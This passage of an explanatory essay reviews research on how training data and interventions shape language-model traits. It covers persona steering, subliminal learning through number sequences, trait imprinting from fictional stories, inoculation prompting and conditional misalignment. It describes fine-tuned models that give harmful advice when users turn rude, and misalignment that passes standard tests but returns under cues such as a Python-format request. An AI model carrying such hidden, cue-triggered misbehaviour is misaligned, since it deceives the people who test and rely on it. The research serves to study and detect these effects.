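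Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, using training data that teaches sycophancy or hallucination (stating invented facts). Without steering, fine-tuning raised the measured traits from 4–34% to 89–100%. The table shows the trait levels that remained with the strongest steering.

| Model | Sycophancy | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
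| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.9% | 94.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 59.8% | 77.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 76.4% | 70.0% |

The steering therefore only partly prevented the trait, and it prevented almost none of the hallucination in Llama. Changing the steering strength had little effect on ability, with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, varying by at most 2.1 percentage points.

Steering did change how the models handled harmful requests. Steering with the hallucination vector cut compliance with one standard collection of these requests from 61.0% to 22.0% in Llama, and from 91.2% to 6.3% in the larger Qwen model. This side effect was much larger than the intended effect. It may mostly have reversed an earlier change, because fine-tuning on the hallucination data seems to have made the models more compliant. Steering with the sycophancy vector had smaller effects that differed between tests. In the larger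 Qwen model, compliance didn't change on the first collection but rose from 42% to 59% on another. A developer who checked only MMLU would have missed even the large changes, though some of the small ones may be noise because each result comes from a single run.

The researchers also subtracted the vectors from the original models as they answered. This brought both traits below 6% in every model, though in one case the answers became much less coherent. The original models had far less of either trait to remove, so the comparison doesn't show that subtraction works better.

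### Ordinary text and measured personality

Training data can change a trait even if nobody chose the data for that purpose. In *Experiences Build Characters*, Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026) further trained separate copies of Llama 3 8B, a model without instruction training, on eleven collections of text, such as classic literature, court opinions and technical forums. They used about 68.6 million tokens for each copy, so the amount of text couldn't explain differences between the copies. They then gave every copy a personality questionnaire of about 1,000 items.

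On a scale from 1 to 5, the original model scored 3.33 for extraversion, and all eleven versions scored lower, between 2.91 and 3.16. Openness ranged from 2.77 after training on court opinions to 3.27 after training on medical papers and Wikipedia. The researchers conclude that experience gives models distinct and stable personalities.

The evidence for this is weak. Random answers would average 3, with a standard deviation of about 1.41. The original model's averages on the five traits were between 3.07 and 3.33, and its standard deviations were between 1.32 and 1.44, so its answers were close to random. This agrees with the earlier finding that base models' scores on two personality questionnaires hardly correlate. Extraversion fell with every collection, so further training of any kind may be the cause. A version trained on the same amount of mixed text would have tested this. The researchers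 also attribute higher extraversion to frequent commands in the text, but the two correlate at about −0.3 across the eleven versions.

### Traits from fictional characters

*Story Imprinting* (2026) describes experiments with better controls. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write 6,000 short stories in which one human character advises another. In 100 of them, the person asking for help becomes insulting, and the helper starts slipping in harmful advice while staying friendly. The researchers then had another model play a user asking for everyday advice. The fine-tuned model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations when the user became rude, and never when the user stayed polite. A model trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of the conversations with a rude user, so writing stories about helpers wasn't enough to cause the effect.

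Preferences can spread in the same way. In another set of stories, the helper's body language suggests that she enjoys or dislikes working on spreadsheets, but she never says so and her advice is always good. The researchers trained the model Kimi K2.6 on these stories, then had it choose between a spreadsheet task and comforting somebody. It chose the spreadsheet 66% of the time after stories of enjoyment, 16% after stories of dislike and 43% after neutral ones. Given a choice between logic puzzles and recommending comforting books or films, neither of which appeared in the stories, it chose the puzzles 61%, 32% and 36% of the time, respectively. The researchers had filtered out stated preferences, so a developer searching the stories for them would have found none.

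Some characters influence the model more than others. In one experiment, researchers trained models on polite helpers who started talking about bees when told not to do something, and dismissive helpers who talked about crows. They also trained models with the animals swapped, in case one habit was easier to learn. Averaged over both versions, the assistant picked up the polite helpers' habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive helpers' in about 10%. But when a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) told the model to be dismissive, the dismissive helpers' habit became the more common of the two. The model had learned both habits, and which one appeared more often depended on the personality being tested.

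The similarity that matters isn't always obvious. In another set of stories, the researchers varied only the university named on the helpers' mugs, clothes or diplomas, adding the name after writing the rest. Although nobody is known to have trained GPT-4.1 to resemble a graduate of an elite university such as Yale, the assistant adopted the habits of helpers from elite universities 49.6% of the time, compared with 21.7% for helpers from other universities.

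These results are hard to explain with the persona selection account, according to which training examples are evidence about the assistant's character. A story about somebody else is weak evidence about the assistant, and talking about bees doesn't fit any familiar character. The researchers suggest instead that the model carries a habit over from one situation to another when it represents the two as similar. They also found that some effects became much weaker when they mixed the stories with ordinary text, so a few such stories in a real training set may have little effect.

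### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, can pass on a trait through data in which a reader would see no sign of it. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the main experiment. A "teacher" model, told to love owls, writes sequences of numbers, and a filter removes anything that refers to the trait. A "student", which starts as a copy of the same model without the instruction, trains on the numbers. The student then names owls more often when asked for its favourite animal.

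A model with two weights shows how this is possible. Its answer to an input x is w · x. A question about owls is the input (0, 1), and a question about numbers is (1, 1). The student starts with weights (0, 0) and the teacher has (0, 1), so the student answers 0 to both questions and the teacher answers 1 to both. Suppose the student is trained on the teacher's answer to the number question, using half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.25. One step changes the student's weights to (0.25, 0.25), which raises its answer to the owl question from 0 to 0.25, although it was trained only on the number question.

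More generally, if the teacher's weights differ from the student's by d, a small step η on input x changes the student's weights by η(d · x)x. The dot product of this change and d is η(d · x)², which is never negative. Every input on which the two models disagree therefore moves the student towards the teacher. But in another model, a question about owls might be the input (1, −1), and the same step would leave its owl score at 0. Real networks are not linear, so this is a simplified version of the argument.

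Blank and colleagues found that a persona-like vector transmits most of the effect. The instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's activations in one direction, and the student learns a similar shift. When the researchers removed that direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the trait reached the student. They could also predict which traits would transfer. Across 16 animals, how well steering produced a preference in Qwen 2.5 7B correlated at about 0.75 with how often the student acquired it. Steering had no effect for four of the animals, and preferences for those four didn't transfer at all.

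Cloud and colleagues saw no transfer between models that started from different random weights, and *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that shared starting weights are necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that they are not necessary. They compared students of biased teachers with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. In the table, a run counts as a success if the student gives the animal its teacher favours a higher probability than any control student does. Most of the models have 160 million weights.

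| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median gain in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

A success rate above about 2% in the third row would be unlikely by chance, so transfer between unrelated models is real. But it is usually tiny, and the medians leave out failed runs. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits can also pass between different models when the teacher answers questions on a broad range of subjects, where its wording can carry more meaning than numbers.

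Part of the signal can be how often each number appears. Tang, Anand and Paulo replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, which kept between 40% and 92% of the transfer in one family of models and between 5% and 36% in another. A statistician could discover that the teacher favoured certain numbers, but couldn't tell from the data alone that they would make a particular model prefer owls, because that depends on the student's weights. Knowing which model wrote the data and what traits it had may be more useful. Even then, a tester can look for the wrong trait, since *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a related trait can sometimes increase more in the student than the trait the teacher had.

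### Inoculation prompting

If a developer knows which unwanted trait her data might teach, she can try to keep the model from learning it by asking for it during training. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model learned both habits. When the researchers put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and left it out of the tests, the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

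The rationale is that training changes a model less when the model already gives the example a high probability. If the model gives the correct token a probability p, training pushes up that token's score in proportion to 1 − p. If the instruction raises a Spanish word's probability from 0.01 to 0.95, the push falls from 0.99 to 0.05. The instruction doesn't mention capitals, so the push towards them remains. Preventative steering relies on the same idea but uses a vector instead of a sentence to supply the trait.

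Tan and colleagues tested this by first teaching a model that Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish, although it doesn't mention the language. A similar association between Alice and capital letters worked less well, so surprise may not be the whole explanation.

Inoculation also greatly reduced the broad misconduct that follows training on insecure code. When "You are a malicious, evil assistant" came before the training examples, the model still learned to write insecure code but rarely misbehaved elsewhere. A prompt that mentioned writing code but not any flaw had no such effect. Betley and colleagues' model stayed well behaved when users in the training examples asked for insecure code, perhaps because the request itself acted as an inoculation. The method isn't perfectly selective. Inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish also weakened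 its use of capitals, for unknown reasons. Some system prompts could also bring the unwanted traits back.

### Whether the trait is gone

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, examined models whose misalignment seemed to have been removed. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, at most 0.4% of the model's answers to the usual test questions were misaligned. When the researchers asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as Python code, 22.3% of the answers were misaligned, even with only 20% insecure code in the mixture.

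Models fine-tuned on 10,000 helpful conversations after the insecure code also passed the usual tests but failed when the prompt contained such cues. So did inoculated models, and even a prompt that meant the opposite of the inoculation prompt could trigger the misconduct if its wording was similar. Betley and colleagues had used a model trained on requested insecure code as a well-behaved control. When the researchers repeated that training with GPT-4.1, the model also misbehaved if a prompt mentioned an educational purpose. These treatments still removed the misconduct from most conversations and made it less common in the rest.

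Repeating standard questions can miss a trait that appears only in certain situations. One model trained partly on poisonous fish recipes gave no misaligned answers to eight standard questions, each asked 100 times. When the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. A tester therefore has to vary the situation, using cues from the training data, other personalities and related traits. Looking inside the model may help, but failing to find a persona vector doesn't prove that the trait is absent. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that a direction the standard method couldn't extract could be recovered using a vector from a related fine-tuned model.

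The programmer of CHESS has an easier job if her program contains an explicit instruction to bring the queen out early. She can delete that line, compare the old and new code to confirm that nothing else has changed, and search the rest for other rules about the queen. If the habit instead comes from the search order and scoring together, her edit is just as exact but also changes how other pieces move, so she too has to play test games. But she can read the scoring routine to work out which opponents to try.

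None of the methods for trained models acts on a trait as precisely as deleting that line. Steering adds the same vector whatever the question, and fine-tuning changes many weights at once. The instruction to avoid goblins did not change Codex's weights, so it had no effect on the habit wherever it was missing. The nearest equivalent to deleting a line is to remove the training examples that produced the trait and retrain from an earlier copy of the model. The developer has to know which examples those were, and if the model picked up the trait from lists of numbers, she may have to discard everything a particular teacher model generated.
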